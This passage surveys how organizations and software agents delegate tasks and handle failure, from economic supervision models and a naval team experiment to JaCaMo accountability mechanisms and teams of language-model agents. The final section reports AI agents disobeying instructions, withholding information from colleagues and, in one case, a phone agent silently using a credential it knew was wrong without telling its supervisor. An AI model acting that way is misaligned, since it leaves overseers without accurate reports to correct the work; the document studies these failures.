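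This changes once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The two can agree on whichever report brings them the most money and split the proceeds. In Tirole's example, where the company can observe only that the pieces have arrived, the engineer becomes useless, so the company would do better not to hire one.

The same thing can happen in the software company. Suppose Mara notices coasting half the time and the bonus is 30.8. When she catches Jonas, he stands to lose a 50% chance of the bonus, which is worth 15.4. Mara's pay is flat, so even a small favor could persuade her not to report him. If Jonas expects this, coasting is worth almost 15.4 to him and hard work only 7.7, so he coasts.

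The company could offer Mara 16 for every case she proves, which is more than Jonas would pay her once she has caught him. But the two may agree before the work starts that Jonas will coast and Mara will share the reward if she catches him. Together they can then expect 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 15.4 = 15.7, against 7.7 if he works hard. To make both kinds of deal unattractive, however good Mara is at noticing, the company has to raise the bonus to at least 50, which is what it would pay without a supervisor.

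Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, study another deal made in advance, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to monitor. In their model, the company can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

Tirole finds one case in which secret deals do no harm. If Mara pays the company a fixed sum and keeps whatever the module earns, she gains nothing by deceiving the company. But she must be willing to bear all the risk, and most of the supervisors in his examples would not be.

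These deals depend on Mara and Jonas trusting each other, since neither can sue if the other breaks a secret agreement. Tirole argues that long relationships make such deals easier to keep, which could explain why organizations hire outside consultants, move civil servants around and bind supervisors with impersonal rules. His direct evidence comes partly from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and that it was very hard to get information from them about their shops. These findings fit the theory, but foremen might also protect people they like without getting anything in return.

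### Teams that share what they earn

Mara and Jonas could also build the module as equal partners. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyzes groups like this. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the problem as one in which members can observe the team's total output but not each other's effort.

Suppose each partner's hard work adds 30 to the module's earnings and takes effort that the partner values at 20. If both work hard, the module earns 60 and the two are better off by 20 in total, after subtracting their effort. But if they split the earnings equally, each receives only 15 of the 30 that their own work adds, which is less than the 20 they value their effort at, so neither works hard.

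No other way of dividing the earnings helps. If one partner coasts, the module earns 30 instead of 60, and nobody can tell who was at fault. To deter both partners, each must lose at least 20 when this happens. Their losses must then total at least 40, but there is only 30 less to share, so someone outside the team has to take at least 10.

Holmstrom gives this job to the principal. Ines could pay each partner 30 if the module earns 60, pay them nothing if it earns less, and keep the difference. If Mara works hard, Jonas gains 10 by working hard too. If he expects her to coast, he should also coast, so the contract allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it. Ines can use this contract without watching anyone, as long as she can keep the money when the team falls short. Partners who own everything jointly can't credibly commit to giving up that money.

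But this arrangement gives Ines a bad incentive, because she earns nothing when both partners work hard and 30 when exactly one does. She could secretly pay Jonas 11 to coast, which is more than the 10 he would gain by working, and keep 19.

*Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen 1987) shows that contracts that rely on an outsider don't generally produce the best effort when team members dislike risk. Among contracts that keep all the money inside the team, the best is what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract. When output is low, it punishes every member except one, who receives what the others lose.

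*Contracts for Teams Under Imperfect Observability* (Dasaratha, Golub and Shah, 2024) characterizes the best contracts when a team's output can depend on its members' efforts in any way and the principal sees only outcomes that depend partly on chance. Incentive pay should rise with a member's own productivity and with how much their effort complements that of productive colleagues, so equal bonuses are not always best. For example, if two programmers write equally good code but only one of them builds tools that make everyone else's work more valuable, the toolmaker should get the larger bonus. The result is mathematical and doesn't show that companies actually pay this way.

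### Who really decides

Bonuses work best when the company knows what it wants. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) considers the problem of finding out which of several projects is worth doing. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. If Mara has formal authority but no time to study the possible designs, her best choice is to approve whatever Jonas proposes, because she might pick something worse on her own. This gives Jonas real authority.

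Should Mara also give Jonas formal authority? Suppose her favorite design is worth 100 to her, and she finds out which one it is with probability 0.4. Jonas finds his own favorite with probability 0.6 if she can overrule him and 0.8 if she can't, because he then has more reason to investigate. If only one of them finds a favorite, the other accepts that proposal. If neither does, they build nothing.

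| Value to Mara of Jonas's favorite | Mara keeps the decision | Jonas gets the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 90 = 72.4 | 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 80 |
| 60 | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 60 = 61.6 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 56 |

Mara should let Jonas decide if their preferences are similar, because she then gains more from his initiative than she loses by giving up control. The table leaves out that she might also investigate less once she can't overrule him.

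More supervision can therefore make a subordinate work more or less. In the bonus example, everyone knows in advance that coasting is wrong, and closer checks make Jonas work harder. When his job is to find out what should be done, Mara is more likely to overrule him if she is more closely involved, so he investigates less. Aghion and Tirole argue that a manager with many subordinates may get more initiative from them because she is too busy to interfere.

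Authority also affects what Jonas tells her. If she can overrule him and wants very different things, he keeps his information to himself because it may help her reject his design. If the decision is his, he gains by helping her learn more, since he will follow her advice only when he has found nothing himself. A reporting duty is therefore hardest to enforce when the leader has formal authority and the subordinate doesn't trust her to use it in his favor.

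Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the principal can take a decision back at a cost. Suppose stopping a project costs Mara 50. She stops Jonas's project if switching to her favorite design would gain her 100, but if it would gain her only 20, she lets him continue even though she knows he has chosen badly. In the repaired supervising duty, by contrast, a task returns after every failure, whatever it costs to start again.

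Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority In Organizations*, doubt that a boss can give formal authority away, because the boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. They therefore see any delegation as informal. Mara can promise not to interfere, but the promise only works if Jonas believes her. In the logic where Mara transfers control to Jonas, by contrast, only he can return it. Real companies probably fall between the two, because a contract or a law can protect some decisions, but few employees could stop a boss from reassigning their work.

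### Instructions that change on the way down

Even people who want to follow instructions may misunderstand them. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, who defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person copied the previous person's version of a text or drawing. A drawing of an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen copies.

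If control equals a at every handover, an organization with n levels preserves aⁿ⁻¹ of the original intention. With 90% control, the two handovers from Ines to Mara to Jonas preserve 81%, and the four handovers in a five-level organization preserve 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

A company can shorten the chain by giving each manager more subordinates. Four handovers separate the top from 625 programmers if each manager has five subordinates, but only two if each has twenty-five. Each manager then has less time for each person, however. Two handovers that each convey 81% of a manager's intentions also preserve about 66% overall, so the flatter company does better only if its busier managers convey more than 81%.

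The formula assumes that nobody corrects a mistake later. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this by arguing that a garbled instruction is unlikely to become correct again further down the chain. That is reasonable if each person hears only from the person directly above. But if Ines shows Jonas the customer's written specification or asks to see a prototype, he can correct what he misunderstood.

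They also mention critics. Calvo and Wellisz argued that loss of control doesn't limit a firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored. Marris and Mueller held that errors grow only in proportion to the length of the chain. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments and go further than Williamson. They conclude from a simulation, in which the quality of communication varies over time, that every organization, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes permanently uncontrollable, even if its environment never changes. The permanence comes partly from their definition, because they call an organization uncontrollable only when the superior has too little information to diagnose the problem and fix it. The simulation can at most support the claim that organizations eventually reach that point, and only if communication in real organizations behaves as their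 equation describes.

This cannot happen in LAO. When Ines puts "the module is ready" on the leader's list and Mara puts it on the programmer's, the fact is the same on both lists. It cannot happen in the logic of power, coordination and control either, because agents there pass on only what they know, so a message stays the same no matter how many agents relay it.

### Rules and reasons together

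A company needs both kinds of model. In the earlier timetable, Jonas has until day 15, when the module returns to Mara. Suppose he realizes on day 5 that he can't finish it. A logic can specify his duty to report this at once and his power to hand the module back. But if the company pays him 1 per day and stops paying when he gives up a task, reporting on day 5 costs him 10, so he has a reason to say nothing until day 15.

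The company can promise to pay him until day 15 whether or not he hands the module back, so he loses no money by being honest. The bonus of 50 still makes hard work worthwhile, because his daily pay doesn't depend on whether the module succeeds. The company spends no more than it would have if he had stayed silent, and Mara gains ten days.

The bonus alone, however, wouldn't determine who has the module after day 5. Jonas would lose his reward, as the contract provides, but no one would have to look for a substitute. The rules must specify that the module returns to Mara, and she also needs her own reason to act on them.

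| Model | What it can settle | What it assumes away |
|---|---|---|
| LAO | who may delegate a task to whom | idleness, since a role in charge always acts, and the cost of checking |
| Duties to monitor and recover | who ought to check and who ought to act on a failure | dishonest reports, and any reason to neglect a duty |
| Pay for results | how large a bonus makes hard work worthwhile | uncertainty about the odds, and any motive besides pay and effort |
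| Tirole on secret deals | whether a supervisor has reason to report honestly | most of the supervisor's other work, and doubts about whether the partners will keep their deal |
| Aghion and Tirole on authority | when the person with the right to decide really decides | bonuses, since in the basic model the agent doesn't respond to money |
| Williamson on levels | how much of an instruction survives a long chain | later correction of mistakes |

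The economic models also largely take the chain of command as given. They start with a principal who may offer the contract and an agent who may accept it, whereas the logics can represent a programmer with two bosses, a vacant role or a task that is no longer on any list.

### Testing two structures on military officers

Researchers have run experiments to test how much an organization's structure matters. The best example to compare with LAO is a study that Dignum and Dignum meant their model to describe. It was part of a command and control program sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research. Diedrich, Entin and colleagues (2003), in *When Do Organizations Need to Change (Part I)?*, put 48 officers from the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey into eight teams of six. The teams commanded simulated ships, aircraft and rescue forces in a mission to capture or destroy bases and take a port.

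Four teams had a functional structure, in which each officer handled one or two specialties, such as air warfare or search and rescue, across the whole area. The other four had a divisional structure, in which each officer commanded one ship and nearly every kind of equipment aboard it. Every team had the same total equipment.

The researchers then designed two versions of the mission. In the functional version, many tasks needed several assets of the same kind, which one specialist could provide. In the divisional version, many tasks needed a mixture of assets in one place, which a single ship could provide. Teams therefore had to coordinate more in the version that didn't suit their structure. Each team kept its structure throughout, trained for four hours and played each version twice, for about 35 minutes at a time.

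| Measure | Result when structure and mission did not match |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that the team acted on | clearly lower (p < 0.001) |
| Amount of talk, as coded by two observers | clearly higher (p < 0.002), and almost double in functional teams |
| Workload, which officers rated every five minutes | slightly higher, but not reliably so |
| Accuracy and speed on the tasks that the team did act on | no significant change |

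Teams whose structure did not match their mission got less done, but they were not noticeably less accurate or slower. Diedrich and colleagues report the difference in workload as marginally significant (p < 0.08), but their test statistic gives that value only in a one-sided test. In a two-sided test, p would be about 0.16. With only eight teams, the study could also easily have missed moderate effects on accuracy and speed. The researchers designed each mission to burden one of the structures, so the result shows that a mismatch can do harm, but it doesn't show how often real organizations have this problem.

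The functional teams talked more and also changed who talked to whom and what they talked about, while the divisional teams kept much the same pattern. A commander could therefore treat an increase in talk as a sign that the structure no longer fits, but the warning signs may differ between structures. When the researchers asked what would have helped, several officers wanted to shift individual tasks from overloaded colleagues to less busy ones, which is delegation between equals without any permanent change in the structure.

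The teams were not allowed to reorganize, and might not have done so anyway. Entin, Diedrich and colleagues (2003) observe in *When Do Organizations Need to Change (Part II)?* that organizations that adapt usually change their strategies and rarely their structure, even when that structure no longer fits.

### What LAO makes of the experiment

In their 2007 paper, Dignum and Dignum reduce the experiment to four workers and four commanders. Agents a1 and a2 can each carry out a search and rescue, and a3 and a4 can each clear mines. The commanders head four organizations:

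| Organization | Structure | Commander's subordinates |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | functional | a1 and a2, both rescue |
| O2 | functional | a3 and a4, both mine clearance |
| O3 | divisional | a1 for rescue and a3 for mine clearance |
| O4 | divisional | a2 for rescue and a4 for mine clearance |

A functional mission might require both rescues, while a divisional mission might require one rescue and one mine clearance. An organization suits a mission if its members are capable of everything the mission requires. O1 suits the mission with two rescues. O3 doesn't, because none of its members can carry out a2's rescue. Its commander can recruit a2 from another commander, and the enlarged O3 then suits the mission.

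(Two slips need correcting. In O2, a4 answers to the rescue commander instead of the mine clearance commander. And the mission for O2 requires two mine clearances that none of the agents can carry out, because its labels don't match theirs.)

This encoding makes tasks impossible that the wrong structure only made harder in the experiment. Officers in that structure could still do the tasks by working together, and they did many of them. The six officers formed one team with the same equipment under both structures. If LAO treated that team as one organization, its members' pooled capabilities would also be the same, and each structure would suit both missions equally well. Dignum and Dignum get a difference between the structures only by treating each commander's group as a separate organization.

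It would be closer to the experiment to keep all the agents in one organization and count how many commanders have to cooperate on a task:

| Task | Functional structure | Divisional structure |
|---|---|---|
| both rescues | 1 commander | 2 commanders |
| a1's rescue and a3's mine clearance | 2 commanders | 1 commander |

The experimenters used much the same idea when they predicted a worse fit wherever officers would have to coordinate more. In LAO, one can already count the commanders a task needs by finding the smallest set of commanders whose subordinates are together capable of the task. But LAO has no costs, so a task that needs two commanders is no harder in LAO than a task that needs one.

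## How does agent software pass tasks back after a failure?

Systems in which agents hand tasks to one another while running also need a way to deal with failure, and three of them take quite different approaches. The Contract Net protocol is a set of messages for awarding tasks by bidding. STEAM is a model of teamwork that Milind Tambe developed in the 1990s, partly for simulated helicopter pilots. JaCaMo is a platform for programming organizations of agents, and researchers in Turin have extended it so that one agent must report a failure and another must deal with it.

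| | Contract Net | STEAM | JaCaMo with the extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the task? | a manager, who picks a bidder | the team, when it agrees on a plan | the designer, through rules about roles |
| Who detects a failure? | the contractor | any member who notices that a role is going undone | the agent with the task, or the platform when a deadline passes |
| Who finds out? | the manager | the whole team | an agent that the designer chose in advance |
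| Who has the task next? | the manager | a teammate who can take over | the chosen agent has to deal with the failure, and may reopen the task |

### Awarding a task by bidding

Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net in 1980 for networks of computers that solve a problem together. An agent with a task to delegate, called the manager, announces the task. Other agents bid, and the manager awards the contract to one of them, called the contractor. In the version the standards body FIPA later published, the contractor finishes by sending either a result or a failure message.

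Suppose Mara announces the module, Jonas and Tom bid, and she chooses Jonas. If he sends a failure message on day 5, she still needs the module, and she already knows that Tom is interested, but the protocol doesn't require her to do anything in response. The deadline in the announcement applies only to bids, so if Jonas is too ill to send a message, Mara would have to set her own timer to notice that the work is late.

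Unlike delegation in LAO, a contract doesn't depend on authority, since Jonas bids only if he wants the work. He can also become a manager by subcontracting part of the module. If his subcontractor fails, the failure message goes to Jonas, not to Mara, so failures are reported back up the chain one contract at a time.

### Teammates who fill the gap

STEAM addresses failures that Tambe saw in battlefield simulations. In one, a commander flew back to base alone and left the rest of the helicopter company in danger. Agents in STEAM therefore commit to a task jointly. If one of them discovers that the task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant, it has to make sure the others know.

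The designer also specifies how the team's task depends on its members' roles. Some tasks need every role and others need only one, and one role can depend on another. Suppose the customer wants a module from Jonas and a manual from Mara. The delivery needs both, so when Jonas falls ill, his teammates can infer that it has become impossible. They then start a repair:

1. Each member works out who has the skills to replace Jonas.
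2. They rule out anyone whose current work is also critical to the team.
3. One of the remaining candidates takes over and tells the team.
4. The new programmer drops any less important commitments that get in the way.

The task goes to a colleague instead of returning to whoever delegated it. If Tom is on the team and has nothing critical to do, he can volunteer without waiting for Mara to act.

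The second step can be too strict. If Mara and Jonas are the only members, Mara can't take over the module, even if she can program and has time for both tasks, because her manual is critical too. The repair then fails, and the team abandons the delivery together, since STEAM also treats abandoning a mission as a joint task.

STEAM also takes the cost of messages into account. An agent announces that a joint task has ended only if

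chance that teammates don't know × cost of their not knowing > cost of the message

For example, helicopter pilots who can see each other clearly don't announce each point they pass on their route. They do report enemy tanks, although their teammates have probably seen them, because the team would lose so much if someone missed one. If there is a 10% chance that Mara hasn't heard about Jonas's illness, and her not knowing would lose the team 50 units, the expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 50 = 5. Someone should tell her if sending a message loses the team only 1. Tambe's agents used only rough values for the probabilities, such as "low" and "high". STEAM counts only the team's losses, whereas an economist would also ask what Jonas loses by reporting.

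Tambe wrote STEAM as 283 rules and used it in separate simulations of helicopter attack and transport missions, and in the RoboCup soccer simulation.

### Missions and obligations

JaCaMo combines three older platforms, which *RV4JaCa* (2022) describes briefly. Programmers use Jason to write the agents, CArtAgO to build the shared tools and resources in the agents' environment, and Moise to describe the organization.

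A Moise description of an organization has three parts. The first lists roles, groups and links between roles. The second divides the organization's goal into smaller goals and groups these into *missions*. The third states which roles must or may take on which missions. Agents commit to the missions that go with their roles. When a goal is ready to be worked on, the platform issues an obligation to the agents committed to it, usually with a deadline.

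Jonas can ignore such an obligation, so it is closer to a duty attached to a role than to being in charge in LAO. Mara delegates in LAO by putting the programmer's role in charge while work is under way, whereas in Moise the designer decides beforehand that the role comes with the mission of writing the module, and Jonas commits to it.

In standard JaCaMo, agents can mark a goal as achieved but not as failed. If one of Jonas's plans fails, his program can try another. If they all fail, the deadline passes, and any later work that depends on the module can't proceed. The designer can add a penalty for missed deadlines, but a penalty won't get the module finished if Jonas is ill.

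### The duty to give an account

*Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2022) starts from this weakness of penalties, which is that an agent may have done its best and failed because of something outside its control. The organization then needs to know what happened, and the information has to reach someone who can act on it.

They define accountability as a relation between an account-giver and an account-taker. Under an agreement (x, y, r, u), agent y may ask agent x for an account of process u once condition r has occurred, and x must then provide one. After x answers, y may ask again. Mara could use such an agreement to ask Jonas about his progress every evening.

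Whoever owes an account must also be able to give it. In an example from Baldoni and colleagues, Harold owns a bakery and promises customers an account of how their bread is made, but Mike kneads the dough and Bart bakes it. Harold can keep his promise only if his employees owe him accounts of their own work. Baldoni and colleagues prove that if every basic task has someone responsible for it, and the agreements build on one another in this way, a chain of agreements connects every part of the process to the person who must account for the whole.

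Such a chain provides a channel back up to the leader, which the logic of power, coordination and control doesn't require. However, an account-taker has the right to ask but no duty to. Mara breaks no rule if she never asks Jonas anything, whereas a leader with a control relation to the programmer would have to check.

As soon as an agent marks a goal as failed, the platform obliges the account-giver to explain, without waiting for a request. It can then oblige the account-taker to treat the problem. In one example, a contractor fails to prepare a building site and reports an error code to an engineer, whose treatment depends on the code. If the site has flooded, the engineer removes the water and declares the failed goal *released*, meaning that nobody needs to achieve it any more, and construction continues. If the contractor has found archaeological remains, the engineer has them removed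 and resets the goal so the contractor can try again.

Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2025), in *Exception handling in multi-agent oriented programming*, develop a separate mechanism for failures that a designer can foresee. In ordinary programming, an exception interrupts a program, and the code that called the failing part usually decides what to do. Agents don't call each other this way, so the designer has to specify who raises an exception and who handles it. For each goal, the designer can define what triggers an exception (a failure, a delay or some other condition), what the report must contain, and which missions include the goals of raising and handling it.

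### Jonas falls ill on the platform

Suppose each employee of the software company has a program that acts for them in JaCaMo. The designer has made the programmer's role responsible for reporting problems with the module and the leader's role responsible for handling them. The run could then go as follows:

| Day | What happens | Who now has an obligation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Jonas commits to the programmer's mission and Mara to the leader's | nobody, as far as the module is concerned |
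| 1 | The specification is finished, so work on the module can begin | Jonas, to have the module ready by day 15 |
| 5 | Jonas falls ill, and his program marks the goal as failed | Jonas, to report the reason and how much he has done |
| 5 | His program reports "ill, half finished" | Mara, to deal with the problem |
| 6 | Mara asks Tom to finish the module | still Mara |
| 16 | Tom delivers it to Mara, who releases the original goal | whoever has the next goal, such as testing |

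Once Jonas's program marks the goal as failed, the platform stops issuing obligations to achieve it. Jonas then only has to explain what happened. This happens even though he fell ill halfway through, which wouldn't be a failed attempt in LAO.

Mara could also reset the goal. But the platform issues obligations to the agents committed to a mission, so the module would go back to Jonas. That makes sense if he will be well tomorrow. For the platform to give it to Tom, Jonas would have to leave the mission and Tom would have to commit to it. In the run above, Tom is helping Mara with her obligation, and the organization has no record that he is writing the module. In their 2022 paper, Baldoni and colleagues left cases where responsibilities change because of an account to future work.

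Under the repaired supervising duty, a failed task goes back to the role that delegated it. In JaCaMo, the designer chooses who handles the failure, and could choose the leader, the director or a colleague uninvolved in the assignment. Escalation also depends on the designer. If Mara can't find a replacement, her program can mark her own goal as failed, but Ines has to step in only if the designer has planned for that failure too.

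### Silence and false reports

A missed deadline can also trigger an exception, which helps if Jonas is too ill to tell his program anything. But it doesn't help much if Jonas also has to raise the exception, because the platform then requires a message from an agent that isn't sending any.

Baldoni and colleagues avoid this problem in a medical example. A patient describes symptoms to a doctor, who sends a prescription to a pharmacist, who sends medicine to the patient. If the medicine hasn't arrived within five days, the patient raises the exception. The patient's program can see whether the doctor has written a prescription. It alerts the doctor if there is no prescription and the pharmacist if there is one. If the pharmacist never received it, they alert the doctor. The software company could likewise give the duty to report a late module to the tester waiting for it.

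But a missed deadline doesn't mark the goal as failed. If Mara buys a module from another firm on day 16 without closing the original goal, Jonas may recover and deliver a second one.

The platform blocks several kinds of improper report. An agent can't raise an exception if its mission doesn't include doing so, if the triggering condition doesn't hold, or if the report has missing or unexpected details. It also can't mark a goal as failed before work on that goal can begin, which can delay useful warnings. If Jonas learns on day 0 that he will be away all month, he can't mark his goal as failed until the specification is finished, so he has to tell Mara in an ordinary message.

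None of these rules checks whether a report is true. Jonas could mark the module as failed and claim to be ill because he would rather do something else. The economists' problem of getting honest reports therefore remains.

### Proofs and worked examples

Baldoni and colleagues support their approach with proofs, working code and examples. The accountability paper works through scenarios involving the bakery, the building site and a pair of truck drivers who can ask each other about delays and then avoid the same roads. *Robust JaCaMo Applications via Exceptions and Accountability* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) accompanied a conference demonstration of the two extensions, and *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2024) presents them as parts of a uniform approach. The examples show that programmers can express these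 arrangements in JaCaMo, but they don't measure how often agents recover from failures, how long recovery takes or how much extra work the designer does.

Baldoni and colleagues describe work as a formula, such as "write the module, then deliver it". They make it robust against a failure by adding the alternative "or the writing fails, and then a recovery takes place". They prove that the enlarged formula counts as complete if the recovery takes place, but they assume that it does, so the guarantee is weaker than the word "robust" suggests. They acknowledge that recoveries can fail too, and that a designer has to stop adding recoveries for recoveries at some point.

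The alternative is also in the wrong place. Because it applies to the whole formula, the work counts as complete once the company has recovered from the failed writing, even if nobody delivers the module. The alternative should replace only the step that failed: "write the module, or fail and recover; then deliver it". The software handles this correctly, since the later goals remain open after Mara releases the failed one.

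*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) calls this work well-founded and practical, but finds it best suited to agents that are somewhat alike and share a view of the task. It also argues that the approach assumes a single account, a sequence of events, is enough. These limits matter if Jonas works for another firm. His program might report an error code that Mara's program doesn't recognize, or she might want to ask whether the finished half of the module is usable. The 2026 paper aims for a more general model in which different kinds of agents, possibly including people, can hold one another to account.

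### Design tools

Dignum and Dignum write that LAO is the formal basis of OperettA, a graphical tool for designing organizations of agents, but this doesn't mean that OperettA runs the logic. In *OperettA*, Okouya and Dignum describe a 2008 prototype built on OperA, Virginia Dignum's earlier method for describing open organizations. The prototype takes its syntax from OperA and the meaning of its terms from an ontology, a machine-readable description of concepts and how they relate.

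The tool checks a design in three ways:

- **Syntax.** Two roles can't have the same name, for example.
- **Structure.** If two roles work together but have no link between them, the tool suggests a dependency. It can also find a dependency that concerns an objective neither role has.
- **Norms.** If a role has to buy food but a norm forbids it to spend money, the tool warns of a possible conflict.

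The norm checks didn't yet cover violations, so a designer could find a missing dependency between the leader and the programmer but couldn't find out that nobody would act if the programmer failed to deliver. Okouya and Dignum's list of features doesn't include LAO's operators for attempting something or seeing to it, or its supervising duty. Every organization meets that duty as printed, so checking it wouldn't have found any problems.

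*AORTA*, a system that lets individual agents reason about their organization, includes a model checker, which examines a program's possible runs before anyone uses it. It can verify, for example, that an agent will eventually believe it holds a certain role. A similar check could in principle establish that Mara's program always comes to believe it must handle a reported failure, but not that the program then handles it.

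### Which conditions became code

The conditions from the logics fare very differently in the extended JaCaMo and in OperettA:

| Condition | What the software does with it |
|---|---|
| Someone has a duty to act after a failure | JaCaMo issues the obligation at run time, if the designer foresaw the failure |
| Someone has a duty to act after a missed deadline | the same, if the designer made lateness a trigger |
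| The delegate has a duty to report a failure | JaCaMo issues the obligation at run time |
| A channel leads from the worker back to whoever must account for the work | the designer has to build it, and a separate tool can check the agreements |
| Roles that work together have a suitable dependency | OperettA checks this at design time |
| The leader can delegate her own task to a role under her authority | absent from the JaCaMo mechanism, where missions follow from rules about roles |
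| Someone has a duty to check on the delegate | not built in, though a designer could add checking as an ordinary goal |
| Nobody keeps passing a task on forever | absent |
| An agent counts as attempting a task | absent |

JaCaMo works well without a definition of an attempt because it relies only on whether an agent has marked a goal as achieved or failed and whether the deadline has passed. This avoids LAO's problem with bad work, but only if someone recognizes that the work is bad. If Jonas's program marks the goal as achieved and the module crashes, the platform still treats the goal as achieved and does not notify Mara. The designer would need to make testing a separate goal, assign it to someone other than Jonas, and specify who must act when the test fails.

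## What happens when language models delegate to one another?

In JaCaMo, the designer decides before the work starts who handles each failure. In a team of language models (programs that read and write text and can operate other software), one model usually decides this during the work. This lead model splits the task into parts and sends an instruction for each part to other models, the workers. When they report back, the lead checks their results, sends out any missing or incorrect parts again, and combines the rest.

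### A lead and its workers

*How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a working system in which a lead model plans how to research a user's question and creates several workers that search at the same time. Each worker has its own context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at once. The workers explore different aspects of the question and pass only the most important findings to the lead, according to a passage that Willison quotes.

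A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of delegating from the benefit of processing more text. Such teams suit questions that split easily, such as listing the board members of many companies. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System* adds that they do less well when the parts of a task depend closely on each other, as in programming. Products still use them for programming, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Claude Code, which delegates subtasks to subagents.

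The lead in such a system has more power than Mara has in LAO. Mara can put an existing role in charge of the module, but the lead can also create a new role and an agent to hold it.

It isn't clear that a team always needs a lead. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a swarm of 45 agents with identical instructions looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. They chose their own targets, discussed them on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each finding. The swarm found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Independent agents that Anthropic had assigned to particular places found 21 flaws while processing 6.5 million tokens. About half of the swarm's flaws were outside those places, and within them the two methods used about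 the same number of tokens per flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the assigned agents missed most of what the swarm found.

Appointing a boss also achieved little when Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours. In some swarms, one agent had the title of CEO and the other agents had orders to take assignments from it. These swarms made games as bad as those made without a CEO. In LAO's terms, the CEO had authority over every other agent, but authority only determines who can assign tasks to whom, not whether anyone divides the tasks sensibly.

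### Why teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records of runs by seven systems and sorted the failures into three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Design and specification | 44.2% | an agent disobeys the task description, repeats a step or loses track of the conversation |
| Coordination | 32.3% | an agent withholds information, ignores a colleague or fails to ask a question |
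| Checking | 23.5% | nobody checks the result, or the check misses a mistake |

The name of the first group is a little misleading because the group includes agents that disobey clear instructions, so the 44.2% doesn't mean that designers wrote bad instructions in almost half of the cases. The last group is probably more important than it looks, since good checking could also have caught many of the mistakes in the other two groups before they reached the user. The shares come from models that are now well over a year old.

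These systems kept all their agents in one shared process. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that each keep their own private information, as agents from different companies would. It lists some failures with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list, such as "undiscovered capability". LAO includes a store of shared organizational knowledge partly to describe the same problem.

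One of Cemri and colleagues' cases is a good test of the formal distinctions. A supervisor agent told a phone agent to look up contact details using an email address as the username. The phone agent read the documentation and found that the username had to be a phone number. It used the email address anyway, without telling the supervisor, and the login failed.

| Distinction | In this case | Does it help to explain the failure? |
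|---|---|---|
| Authority | the supervisor could give the phone agent orders | no, the authority was in order |
| Attempt, as LAO defines it | logging in with the email address could not succeed, so it was not an attempt | no, and the supervising duty would never start |
| Delegating an action or a goal | the phone agent followed the instruction and missed its purpose | yes |
| Coordination | the phone agent had information that the supervisor needed | yes |
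| Control | the supervisor could have asked why the login failed | partly |

The distinction between actions and goals suggests that the supervisor should have asked for the contact details without specifying a username. The phone agent would then have had no reason to use the wrong one. Coordinational responsibility also describes the phone agent's silence quite well. LAO's definition of an attempt is the least useful.

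A channel for reporting does not guarantee good group decisions either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision such as whom to hire. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. The agents could discuss everything before voting. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. In the logic of power, coordination and control, an agent that receives a piece of information knows it, but in Anthropic's experiment, agents kept facts to themselves or gave too little weight to a colleague's fact.

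### Finding the decisive mistake

When a team of agents fails, its developers need to know which agent to fix. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can identify that agent. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems, and three experts marked the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. This took the experts about 84 hours, and they were initially unsure about 15–30% of their answers. The models' best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

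Methods have improved since. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared them on the same failures, without telling the models the right answer to the original task:

| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
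| Giving a model the whole record at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Best result in the comparison | 74.1% | 32.8% | 68.8% | 50.0% |

Liao and colleagues' own method produced three of the four best results. It traces back from the visible failure through the earlier information the agents used, then works forward through the same steps to find where mistakes entered and whether they were corrected. A separate search looks for agents that kept repeating the same useless step. Finally, a model considers at most four suspected mistakes and judges which correction would have saved the task.

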